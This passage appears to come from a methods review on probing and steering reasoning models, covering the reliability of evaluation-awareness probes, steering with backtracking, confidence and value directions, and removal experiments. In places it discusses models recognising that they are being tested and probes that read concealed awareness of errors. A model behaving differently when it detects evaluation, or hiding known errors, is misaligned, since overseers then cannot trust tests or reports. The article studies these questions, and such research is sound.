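One objection is that the framings don't all describe the same thing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, distinguishes rewordings that preserve what a prompt measures from changes that make it measure something else. A private chat and a half-finished agent task differ in more than wording, and a direction that contrasts supervision with a private chat may partly represent privacy. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs, so the framings are no more extreme than existing practice. That is weak support, because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and would include almost any correlation. The experiment does establish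 that published methods leave the choice of framing open, and that this choice can decide the result.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël measured the effect of such choices with generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. It treats each condition that a researcher could acceptably have chosen differently, such as the wording of a prompt or the set of test items, as a *facet* of the measurement. It then divides the variance in the scores among the facets, the things being measured (here, models) and their interactions.

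The interaction between model and framing is the important part. If one framing raised every model's score by 0.05, it wouldn't affect any comparison between models. But if model A scores higher than model B under one framing and lower under another, then the ranking depends on the framing. The generalizability coefficient measures how far a ranking would hold up under other choices:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

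Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw the interaction between model and framing, σ²_mi the interaction between model and test items, and σ²_res everything else. The researcher averages over k framings and n sets of items. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking doesn't depend on these choices, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8.

Suppose the four variances are 1, 8, 0.5 and 0.5. This is what the formula gives:

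| Framings (k) | Sets of items (n) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.88 |

With a single framing, using a hundred times as many items makes almost no difference, because σ²_mw is divided only by k. The researcher measures the ranking under that framing more precisely, but that ranking may still be wrong for every other framing. Adding items makes much difference only once the researcher has averaged over enough framings.

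Noël's figures for Qwen2.5 are more extreme than this example. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and Eρ² was 0.018 with one framing and one set of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings with the study's four sets of items would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine framings, but this estimate holds only if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.

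A low coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the method is bad, since the coefficient is also low when the models hardly differ. The 0.8% for the model's share of the variance comes from one family of four models. The share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2, where Eρ² for a single framing was 0.263. But in all three families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models.

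Details that papers rarely report also affected the results. Noël implemented the published method in 12 ways, varying choices such as which tokens to average over and which layers to include. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance. Chaudhary and colleagues had already found that GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) than with two alternatives.

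The score takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so even a meaningless direction scores well above zero. Noël built such directions by randomly swapping which answer counted as "evaluation" in each training pair, a form of control task. These directions reached 70–116% of the scores that Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported was more robust. Allowing for the choice of the best layer lowered its correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56, although Noël couldn't test the trend with other framings.

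Noël limits the conclusion to the measuring method. A model could represent evaluation clearly and still get an unstable score from a direction built with one pair of prompts. Also, a coefficient close to 1 wouldn't show that the score measures evaluation awareness. Kishore shows the same problem in simulated ratings of language learners' writing. Averaging over four prompts and three models gave a coefficient of 0.93, yet the ratings still favoured longer answers more than human raters did. Because all the prompts and models shared this bias, it counted as reliable signal.

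### What carries over to checking and reconsidering

Chulo and Joshi built all 45 of their probes with a single added phrase, from stories that one model wrote in response to one kind of request. Nobody knows how much the probes' directions would change if the phrase were "The narrator is currently". Comparing probe scores between models or layers would require several phrases.

Noël's figures don't apply to most studies of checking, because Noël measured how well a score ranks models, while most of those studies test whether a probe can distinguish sentences within one model. Such studies measure sentences, so the relevant interaction is between sentence and prompt. A probe could rank sentences in nearly the same order under every prompt and still be useless for comparing models.

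Checking is also easier to separate from the question, dataset and prompt. Whether a prompt is an evaluation is normally fixed for the whole conversation, so researchers have to compare different prompts. But a model may check one step of a trace and not the next, so researchers can compare steps within the same trace. Studies that label whole traces, such as that of Nyandwi and colleagues, lose this advantage.

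Comparisons within traces don't remove every cue. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on Qwen3-32B to detect reasoning sentences in which the model shows awareness of being tested, and reported 95.1% accuracy. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined their data and found that a classifier that only counted words reached 96.5%. Its strongest cues included "test" and "hypothetical". Part of the published test set also appeared in the training set, but the classifier still reached 96.0% after *PRISM* removed the duplicates and kept related prompts together.

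### A crossed design for checking

A test of a checking probe could borrow Devbunova's 2×2 and add Noël's variation in prompts. Each example starts with a step that the model has already taken, such as "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, so it arrives at 11:05." The researcher then writes four continuations:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the result | Wait, 85 minutes before 11:05 is 9:40, so that's right. | 85 minutes before 11:05 is 9:40, so that's right. |
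| Moves on | Wait, the connection leaves at 11:20, so there are 15 minutes to change. | The connection leaves at 11:20, so there are 15 minutes to change. |

The effect of checking is the average difference in the probe's score between the rows, and the effect of the word "wait" is the average difference between the columns. If the average scores are 2.0 and 1.4 in the top row and 0.5 and −0.1 in the bottom row, checking raises the score by 1.5 and "wait" raises it by 0.6, so the probe responds to both, but mostly to checking.

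"So that's right" appears only in the top row, so the researcher should also include checks that find a mistake and checks that end without comment. The researcher also needs the same four cells in several subjects, such as arithmetic, history and computer code. Every subject must supply both rows, or the design repeats the flaw in Sahoo and colleagues' data. Training the probe on two subjects and testing it on the third shows whether it has learned something common to all three.

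Finally, each passage should appear after about ten differently worded instructions, such as "Solve this step by step" and "Work out the answer and show your reasoning". Kishore's rule excludes "Check every step" because it asks for the behaviour itself, but that instruction would make a useful separate test. If a model is told to check every step and moves on without checking, a good probe should still score the passage as moving on. The researcher trains the probe with some of the instructions, tests it with the rest, and reports the score for each instruction, since an average could hide one under which the probe fails.

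Combining 20 starting steps in each of three subjects with four continuations and ten instructions gives 2,400 short passages. The researcher should then test the probe on traces that the model wrote itself, pairing each sentence that recalculates an earlier result with one from the same trace that doesn't. The two sentences in each pair have the same question and prompt, but checks tend to come late in a trace, so the comparison sentences should come equally often from just before and just after the check.

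## Steering experiments: can the direction produce the behaviour?

Steering can test whether a probe's direction affects what a model does. Changing the words, the dataset or the prompt only shows what the probe responds to when the model reads a text. If adding the direction to the model's activations makes the behaviour more common in the text it then generates, the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, at least in that model, at that layer and at that strength.

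Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to produce backtracking, but that direction may still play little part in the model's ordinary backtracking. Researchers also often steer with large vectors, and several studies add one about as long as the activation itself.

### Controls for a steering experiment

A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model and may make it hesitate or start again, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size. For example, in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), one direction stopped a 2-billion-parameter model from wrapping its output in code-block markers on every query, and none of 100 random directions did.

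Random directions are a fairly weak control, though. That model's activations have 2,304 numbers each, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2304) with any given direction. A random push of size 100 therefore moves the activation by only about 2 along whatever direction the model uses for backtracking. Directions for other behaviours are a stricter control, because they come from differences that occur in the model's own activations. If a vector for deduction raised backtracking as much as the backtracking vector did, the effect wouldn't be specific.

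It also helps to compare the effects of adding and subtracting the vector. If steering merely disturbed the model, both should have much the same effect, so opposite effects are evidence that the direction itself matters.

Choosing the outcome measure takes as much care as choosing the comparison. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features that affect how likely an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model is to write "wait" next. They found the features with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, in this case the reasoning model and its base model. Of 32,768 features, they examined the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it.

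Strengthening many of the features that promote "wait" soon produced strings such as "WaitWait...". Ranking features by the number of cue words they produce would place these among the best backtracking directions. Strengthening some features that suppress "wait" made the model return to its initial approach or express uncertainty. These examples all continue a single trace, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are. The researchers also tried four features on 100 mathematics problems. The one that promotes "wait" lengthened answers by 45%, while accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. With the three that suppress it, accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%.

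Even when used sensibly, "wait" can signal two different behaviours. *Oops, Wait* (2026) locates the point in a trace where the answer's probability jumps, and finds that "wait" tends to extend or revise the reasoning before that point and introduce a recheck after it. More uses of "wait" could therefore reflect an increase in either behaviour. Better measures include whether the answer changes, how often the model proposes an answer, and whether it redoes a calculation, as judged by people who don't know which traces were steered.

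### Vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing

Venhoff and colleagues steered three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations in passages GPT-4o had labelled with that behaviour, subtracted the overall average, and scaled the result to the size of a typical activation. To choose a layer, they skipped early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's vectors for particular words, and estimated how much the vector at each remaining layer would change the model's next-token probabilities. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 12 for all the behaviours.

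This estimate measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a vector could score well just by disrupting the model's predictions. The researchers then tested the effect on behaviour by steering each model on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty estimation and example testing increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as the matching behaviour, and subtracting them reduced it. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in a chart.

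Opposite effects on new tasks in three models are good evidence that the vectors do more than disturb the model. But the paper reports no comparison with random directions, and GPT-4o labelled both the passages used to compute the vectors and the steered text. If GPT-4o tends to label a certain phrase as backtracking, the vector will make that phrase more likely and inflate the measured effect.

The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty were also moderately correlated. Venhoff and colleagues conclude from the steering results that the two behaviours have fundamentally different mechanisms. However, adding one vector also adds part of the other. If their cosine were 0.5, a push of 10 along the backtracking vector would move the activation by 5 along the uncertainty vector, and the model might backtrack because it had become less certain. Researchers could test this by removing the shared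 part before steering:

v′ = v_b − (v_b·u) u

Here v_b is the backtracking vector and u is the uncertainty vector scaled to length 1. If v′ still made the model backtrack, uncertainty along u couldn't fully explain the backtracking.

### A direction from the sentence before

Ward and colleagues, who include Venhoff, took their vector from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They used layer 10 of 32 in a version of the base model Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

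They then fed the same traces to the base model and computed a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations raised the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm" about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model.

Ward and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason repurposes a direction that the base model already has. This seems plausible, though the negative result depends on counting words. The base model never produced the reasoning model's pattern of "wait" and "hmm", but the count would have missed it if steering made the model change course without using those words.

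The study has better controls than most. The researchers compared the base model's backtracking vector with random noise, the average activation, a scaled-up copy of each activation, and vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. The backtracking vector raised the share of "wait" clearly more than any of these.

But noise alone also increased backtracking. Ward and colleagues mention that the noisy outputs were coherent and seemed to contain more backtracking, and they leave this for future work. The noise may cause a mistake that the model then corrects, much as models steered off topic sometimes return to the question. The backtracking would be real, but the added vector would carry no information about it. Part of any steering vector's effect may arise this way, so the fair comparison is with noise of the same size, not with an unsteered model.

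The word count also exaggerates the effect, because GPT-4o labelled 48% of the sentences with "wait" as backtracking under strong steering, down from 63%. For example, if steering tripled the number of such sentences from 100 to 300, the number labelled as backtracking would increase by a factor of only 2.3, from 63 to 144.

Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the vector simply makes the model more likely to write "wait". This method applies the model's final step directly to a vector from an earlier layer, giving a score for each possible next token. The base model's layer-10 vector did not significantly raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they steered the model less well.

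This rules out a direct route from the vector to the word, but the 22 later layers could still convert it into a prediction of "wait". The vector also comes from a point about ten tokens before the backtracking, so we wouldn't expect it to raise the word's score immediately even if it represented "a 'wait' is coming soon". Ward and colleagues think the vector captures a more abstract concept. The logit lens result is compatible with that, but also with the vector representing a plan to write a particular word.

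### Steering backtracking with confidence

Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by building a direction without using backtracking. In three 32-billion-parameter models, they paused each trace after an answer proposal and added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They computed the average rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. To get the direction, they subtracted the mean activation for low ratings from the mean for high ones. For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the mean activation at earlier proposals from the mean at final ones.

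They then steered only the last token of an answer proposal and measured the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word such as "wait" or "but". Separately, they measured how steering changed the confidence rating. The table gives the difference between subtracting and adding each direction.

| Direction fitted to | Backtracking word: Olmo 3 | Backtracking word: Qwen3 | Backtracking word: DeepSeek distilled | Confidence (0–9): Olmo 3 | Confidence (0–9): Qwen3 | Confidence (0–9): DeepSeek distilled |
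|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.645 | 0.744 | 4.72 | 4.29 | 6.09 |
| Stated confidence, positions matched | 0.506 | 0.561 | 0.695 | 4.69 | 2.73 | 6.13 |
| Commitment | 0.556 | 0.641 | 0.814 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| Probability of a backtracking word | 0.786 | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.08 |

The confidence direction changed the probability of a backtracking word about as much as the commitment direction did. In Olmo 3, for example, subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability by 0.36 and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22. But the commitment direction had little effect on the confidence rating.

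The second and fourth rows are controls. Models tend to state higher confidence later in a trace, so the confidence direction might encode only position. Cheng and colleagues refitted it using high and low ratings from similar positions, which removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking words. The direction might also encode only the probability of a backtracking word. When they fitted a direction to that probability, it changed the probability more than any other direction did but hardly affected stated confidence.

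General disruption of the model's activations is unlikely to explain the confidence direction's effect on confidence. Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, and the other fitted directions didn't reproduce its effect. However, the table has no random directions for comparison, and at full strength the added vector was as long as a typical activation.

The logit lens suggests why the transfer works only one way. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction promotes words such as "flawless", and its reverse promotes words such as "questionable". The reversed commitment direction promotes "However" and "But". In Olmo 3, the unreversed commitment direction also promotes the token that begins the end-of-reasoning tag. The commitment direction may therefore act largely on the words the researchers counted, which would do little to change a digit on a confidence scale.

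The confidence and commitment directions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averaged 0.028 in the layers around the best site for steering and never exceeded 0.122. Perpendicular directions can still have the same effect, because later layers can respond to several directions at once. For example, if later layers respond to x + y, a push along x changes the output as much as an equal push along y. So even when steering along one direction produces a behaviour, other directions may produce it too.

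Cheng and colleagues also measured outcomes that don't depend on cue words. When they kept adding the confidence direction after a mid-trace proposal, the rest of the trace was 1,323 tokens shorter on average, and the models made 2.0 to 6.2 fewer additional proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting the direction added 2,511 tokens and 3.3 to 6.0 proposals. Most traces in this study contain only one distinct answer, so a large part of this change is probably in how often the model goes back over an answer it will keep.

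Steering Olmo 3 weakly toward confidence from the start reduced its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the loss. This is consistent with the direction suppressing some useful revisions as well as redundant ones.

In another experiment, instead of steering, they reworded the answer proposal to sound confident. This hardly changed the probability of a backtracking word in two of the models, while steering lowered it considerably in all three. However, adding an extra confident sentence after the proposal ended the reasoning more often than steering did, so the wording of a trace can also affect when a model stops.

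### An axis for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) obtained similar effects in *The Value Axis*, using a direction from a guessing game. They asked whether Qwen3-8B tracks value, meaning how likely its current approach is to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The player eventually discovers the rule and from then on satisfies it on the first attempt.

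In the first paragraph after this discovery, the researchers found the token that satisfies the rule. They subtracted the mean activation before that token from the mean activation after it, then averaged these differences over conversations. In the sentence "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the difference is the mean activation over the words after the dash minus the mean over the words before it.

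At layers 21 and 22, the direction separated "before" from "after" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 new rules. This doesn't establish that the direction measures value. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position would also separate them perfectly within any one paragraph.

Other results are harder to explain by position. Jiang and colleagues compared traces on AIME mathematics problems within the same 500-token stretches. Traces with a backtracking phrase scored lower on the axis, and the score fell sharply just before the phrase. The model also scored higher on the axis when given correct code than when given the same code with its lines shuffled.

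Steering towards high value reduced the share of AIME traces with a backtracking phrase, and steering towards low value increased it. Steering also changed how often the model said its answer was correct. When the researchers asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the effect reversed, so the direction doesn't just promote the word "yes". On coding problems, steering towards high value produced shorter programs with fewer comments. The effect sizes appear only in charts, and the main steering experiments don't include random directions.

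The effect on length could explain some of the drop in backtracking. A trace counted as backtracking if it contained any of 13 phrases, including "wait", "actually" and "hmm", so a direction that only made the model write less would lower the count. If every 100 tokens had a 2% chance of containing such a phrase, 45% of 3,000-token traces would count as backtracking, compared with 33% of 2,000-token traces. Reporting phrases per 1,000 tokens would separate the effect on backtracking from the effect on length.

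Jiang and colleagues also trained copies of the model to choose a particular word from a list. The preferred word then scored highest on the axis in 36% of trials, up from 21%, and a model wrote fewer comments when asked to use its preferred word in a program. The researchers take this as a sign that one general estimate of success affects how confidently the model proceeds. They caution that the axis may include peculiarities of the guessing game and that they studied mainly one model.

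### What to call the direction

Researchers have changed backtracking by steering with directions they named after backtracking (Ward and colleagues), confidence (Cheng and colleagues) and value (Jiang and colleagues). Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found another direction by training models in a maze and comparing rewarded with punished paths. They interpret it as an estimate of how well things are going for the model relative to its goals. Jiang and colleagues point out that steering with this direction also changes backtracking and stated confidence.

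Researchers name each direction after the examples they compared to find it. Steering with a direction could produce backtracking even if the direction encoded low confidence or poor progress, as long as the model tended to backtrack when either occurred. The steering results therefore don't establish that a model has a backtracking direction. Ward and colleagues suggest that their vector may represent something more abstract, which the base model and the reasoning model use differently.

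To choose between names for a direction, researchers need cases where the names imply different values. Cheng and colleagues noticed traces in which the model comments on how long it has already spent and settles for its current answer without sounding confident. A direction for confidence should take a low value there, while a direction for commitment should take a high one. In the opposite case, a model has solved an easy problem and checks its answer because the user asked it to. Directions for confidence and for checking should both take high values during that check.

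The studies used different models, so their directions can't be compared by angle. Researchers could build all four directions in the same model, then steer with each after removing the part it shares with the others. If the backtracking vector lost most of its effect without the part it shares with the confidence direction, "confidence" would be the better name for it.

### Good steering directions can be poor detectors

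When Ward and colleagues used their steering vector as a probe, it was active almost everywhere in the traces, including where the model didn't backtrack, and was sometimes absent where it did. This finding comes from case studies, and they don't report an AUROC. They suggest that the direction is one of several signals that combine to trigger backtracking, which would also explain why steering with it produced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at low ones.

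Steering with a signal can produce a behaviour even if the signal detects that behaviour poorly. Suppose a model has eight independent signals, each following a bell curve, and backtracks when their sum is in the top 2% of its usual values. Adding one standard deviation to a single signal raises the rate of backtracking from 2% to about 4.5%, and adding six raises it to just over half. Without steering, that signal detects backtracking with an AUROC of only about 0.74. If a researcher flagged the 10% of sentences where the signal was highest, they would catch about a third of the backtracking, and more than 90% of the flags would be false alarms.

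Cheng and colleagues saw a similar split in the distilled DeepSeek model. The confidence direction had its largest effect on backtracking words in that model, yet its value at an answer proposal had no correlation with whether the proposal was final. That correlation was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen3. In the DeepSeek model, the direction's value did still correlate with the probability of a backtracking word.

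A direction can also detect a situation accurately without producing the expected behaviour. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places and things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in mean activations between these questions and questions about real things separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.0, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A direction built from words that begin refusals represented the act of refusing, but it detected the invented cases with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

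A probe's score depends on how activations differ between examples, while steering depends on how later layers respond to a change in the activations. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 during backtracking and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. A probe on that number would detect backtracking perfectly, but changing the number would not affect the model's output.

The angle between the two directions also doesn't predict whether steering will work. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that both detected and controlled the code-block markers, but it was nearly perpendicular to a difference of means for the same behaviour. The difference of means for invented things was also nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusal.

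The distance between the two groups of activations doesn't help much to predict steering success either, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours. The consistency of the activation differences across training pairs is a better guide. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the differences in individual pairs were closer in direction to the average difference.

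Detection and steering need separate tests, and *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, scores them separately. They may also need separately trained vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that, in Gemma 2 models, vectors trained to predict text detected concepts better than vectors trained on preferences between responses. Someone who wants to monitor a model for backtracking should therefore fit a probe for that purpose, even if they already have a vector that reliably makes the model backtrack.

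## Removal and patching: does the model use what the probe reads?

To test whether a model relies on a direction in its ordinary reasoning, researchers remove the direction and see whether the behaviour stops. Steering can't show this. If a model checks its work just as often without the direction that a probe for checking reads, the direction isn't necessary for checking, even if the probe scores well.

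### Information a model doesn't need

Models can encode information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences about equally well from both kinds of network. For one network design, accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

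Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random word vectors instead, both figures were about 63%. In an artificial task, the researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings that a network had to compare. The letter was irrelevant to the right answer, but a probe could still identify which strings contained it.

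Language models predict text of every kind, so most properties may be useful for some of their predictions. A model could therefore encode that a sentence reconsiders an earlier claim because this helps it predict the next word of a novel, but not use that information when it solves a problem.

### Amnesic probing

To remove what a linear probe reads, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

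h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

For the probe from the first section, with w = (2, 0) and b = −4, this turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). Every activation now scores −4, so the probe can't distinguish any two examples.

A new probe might still find the property along another direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removes directions in rounds. The researchers train a probe, remove its directions, train another on what is left, and stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. If W holds a probe's weights and P is the matrix that performs the removal, then W P h = 0 for every activation h. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how its behaviour changes.

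The method was tested on BERT's last layer, whose activations have 768 numbers, by measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing hundreds of directions would damage almost any model, so the same number of random directions was also removed for comparison.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right, nothing removed (%) | Words right, random directions removed (%) | Words right, property removed (%) |
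|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is good. Removing the directions for the 12 types lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. BERT also began to confuse parts of speech, as expected. In a version of the task that hid each word from BERT, it predicted a noun or verb at 200 of about 12,700 places where the text had a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation. After the removal, it did so at 3,982 of them. The evidence for grammatical relations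 is much weaker, because removing them took out 738 of 768 directions, and BERT could hardly predict anything after losing that many random directions either.

Phrase boundaries are the main example of information that a probe can read but BERT seems to use only slightly, and only when the word it is predicting is hidden. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions when the word was visible. When the word was hidden, removing phrase starts and ends worsened them by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

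Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal. They tested only six properties and removed a different number of directions for each, so this is weak evidence that accuracy and the effect of removal are unrelated in general.

Cue words can also confound removal experiments. Suppose a probe for backtracking detects only whether the model is about to write "wait". Removing the probe's direction would make the word rarer, so a keyword count would show less backtracking even if the model changed its answers as often as before.

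Researchers have run few such tests on reasoning. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) removed probe directions from models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, which changed their behaviour about as little as removing random ones. The best evidence that particular components are necessary for checking comes from Lee and colleagues, who stopped a model from verifying its answers by disabling as few as three attention heads. They found these heads by starting from weights linked to words such as "success" and "incorrect", not from a probe.

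### A probe that predicts wrong answers

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to use a probe's signal to improve a model's reasoning. They trained linear probes to predict whether a reasoning trace would end in a wrong answer, using the activation at the trace's last token. They trained the probes on 100 competition mathematics problems and, for some models, tested them on another 200.

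For Qwen2.5-3B, the model they studied most, the probe's AUROC was 0.95. The model's stated confidence reached only 0.67, since it rated its wrong answers almost as high as its right ones (on average, 4.55 versus 4.87 out of 5). Agreement among five sampled answers reached 0.82. Across nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes scored between 0.67 and 0.98 in cross-validation on the training problems.

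The probe's AUROC was already 0.79 after the first step of the trace, while a TF-IDF classifier using the text of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them. In one example, a model has to work out how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres a day each. It multiplies the daily total by 30 instead of 7 and rates its confidence 5 out of 5, but the probe gives the trace a 93% chance of being wrong.

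They then tried to use the signal in four ways, on the 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one:

- **Steering:** subtract the probe's direction while the model writes.
- **Selection:** generate several traces and keep the one that the probe rates least likely to be wrong.
- **Retries:** prompt the model to review its answer and correct any errors.
- **Patching:** take activations from a trace that reached the right answer and put them into a new attempt at the same problem.

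| Intervention | 3B: comparison (%) | 3B: result (%) | 7B: comparison (%) | 7B: result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's direction | 53 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| Select from 12 traces with the probe, compared with at random | 56 | 62 | 72 | 70 |
| Retry every answer | 60 | 57 | 70 | 67 |
| Retry only wrong answers, identified with the answer key | 60 | 61 | 70 | 71 |
| Blend in activations from a right trace, half and half | 65 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
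| Subtract the probe's direction, on the patching problems | 65 | 65 | 33 | 47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare the probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it.

### Awareness of errors or of difficulty

Like Zhang and colleagues' probe, this one could achieve its high AUROC by recognising hard problems, since each test problem had only one trace. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model is aware of errors. Recognising hard problems would also explain the early signal, because after one step the model often hasn't made its mistake yet, and the probe must then be predicting an error rather than detecting one. The text classifier had less information than the probe because it read only the first step, while the activation also depends on the question.

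To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces on the problems that had both. The difference, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.55 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.63 for the 7-billion one and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.13 for a 14-billion-parameter model, which is outside the range of 0.55 to 0.83 given in the paper's text.

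These differences are much smaller than an AUROC of 0.95 would suggest. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d = 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and d = 0.13 to about 0.54. Most of the 3-billion-parameter model's score therefore probably comes from differences between problems. Some of it seems to come from the trace itself, as in the cow example, where the problem is easy.

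For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only model in the study trained to reason at length, the probe's AUROC was 0.85. But when right and wrong traces for the same problem were compared, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected (d = −0.30, p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues point out that only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces, which is too few to rule out a real effect. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the probe detects errors in this model rather than hard problems.

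Unfinished traces could also have helped the probes. The researchers list output limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens but don't explain how they scored traces that reached the limit. A trace that stops partway has a very different last token from one that ends with an answer. This might explain why the 72-billion-parameter model had the highest AUROC (0.98) even though it got only 33% of problems right, compared with 53% for the 3-billion-parameter model. On the 89 traces used to study the first step, the last-token probe scored 0.80, so the 0.95 for the last token and the 0.79 for the first step shouldn't be compared to show how the score changes over a trace.

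Probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 and 0.55 on school science questions, whereas a general awareness of error should also carry over to other subjects.

### What the four interventions tested

Two of the interventions, selection and retries, don't test whether the signal is causal. Selection tests whether the probe can rank several traces for the same problem, without changing the model. At least one of the 12 traces was right for 88% of problems with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one, but the trace the probe chose was right for only 62% and 70%, little or no better than choosing at random. This is further evidence that the probe mostly detects difficulty. Retries test whether the model can repair an answer. It usually couldn't, even when the researchers used the answer key to choose which answers to retry, so a perfect probe would have gained only one point.

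Steering comes closer to a test of cause. If a model used an internal sign of error to decide when to check its work, removing that sign should make it check less and get more answers wrong. Yuan and colleagues expected the opposite, that removing the error direction would produce correct reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed it, which is some evidence that these models don't rely on the direction. It would be more informative to strengthen the signal and count how often the model goes back over its work. Jiang and colleagues did this with their value axis and found that steering towards low value increased backtracking.

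Yuan and colleagues may also have removed a direction somewhat different from the one the probe reads. They fitted the probe to rescaled activations, so they needed to convert its weights back before steering, and their published code doesn't show whether they did.

The patching effect is large but hard to interpret. An equal blend of activations from two traces may not resemble anything the model normally computes, and it could ruin the output whether or not the error signal has a role. The researchers didn't try blending in activations from another wrong trace, which would have shown how much damage any foreign activation does. Oddly, replacing the activation completely did less harm than blending. It left the 3-billion-parameter model at 35% and the 7-billion-parameter model unchanged at 33%.

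In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the percentages for that model are consistent with a set of 15 problems, which would mean the gain was from five right answers to seven. An experiment that small can't show whether the signal can be used to fix errors. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports improvements of more than 15 percentage points from steering based on correctness, apparently in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). In that study, removing single sparse autoencoder features that correlated with correctness had almost no effect.

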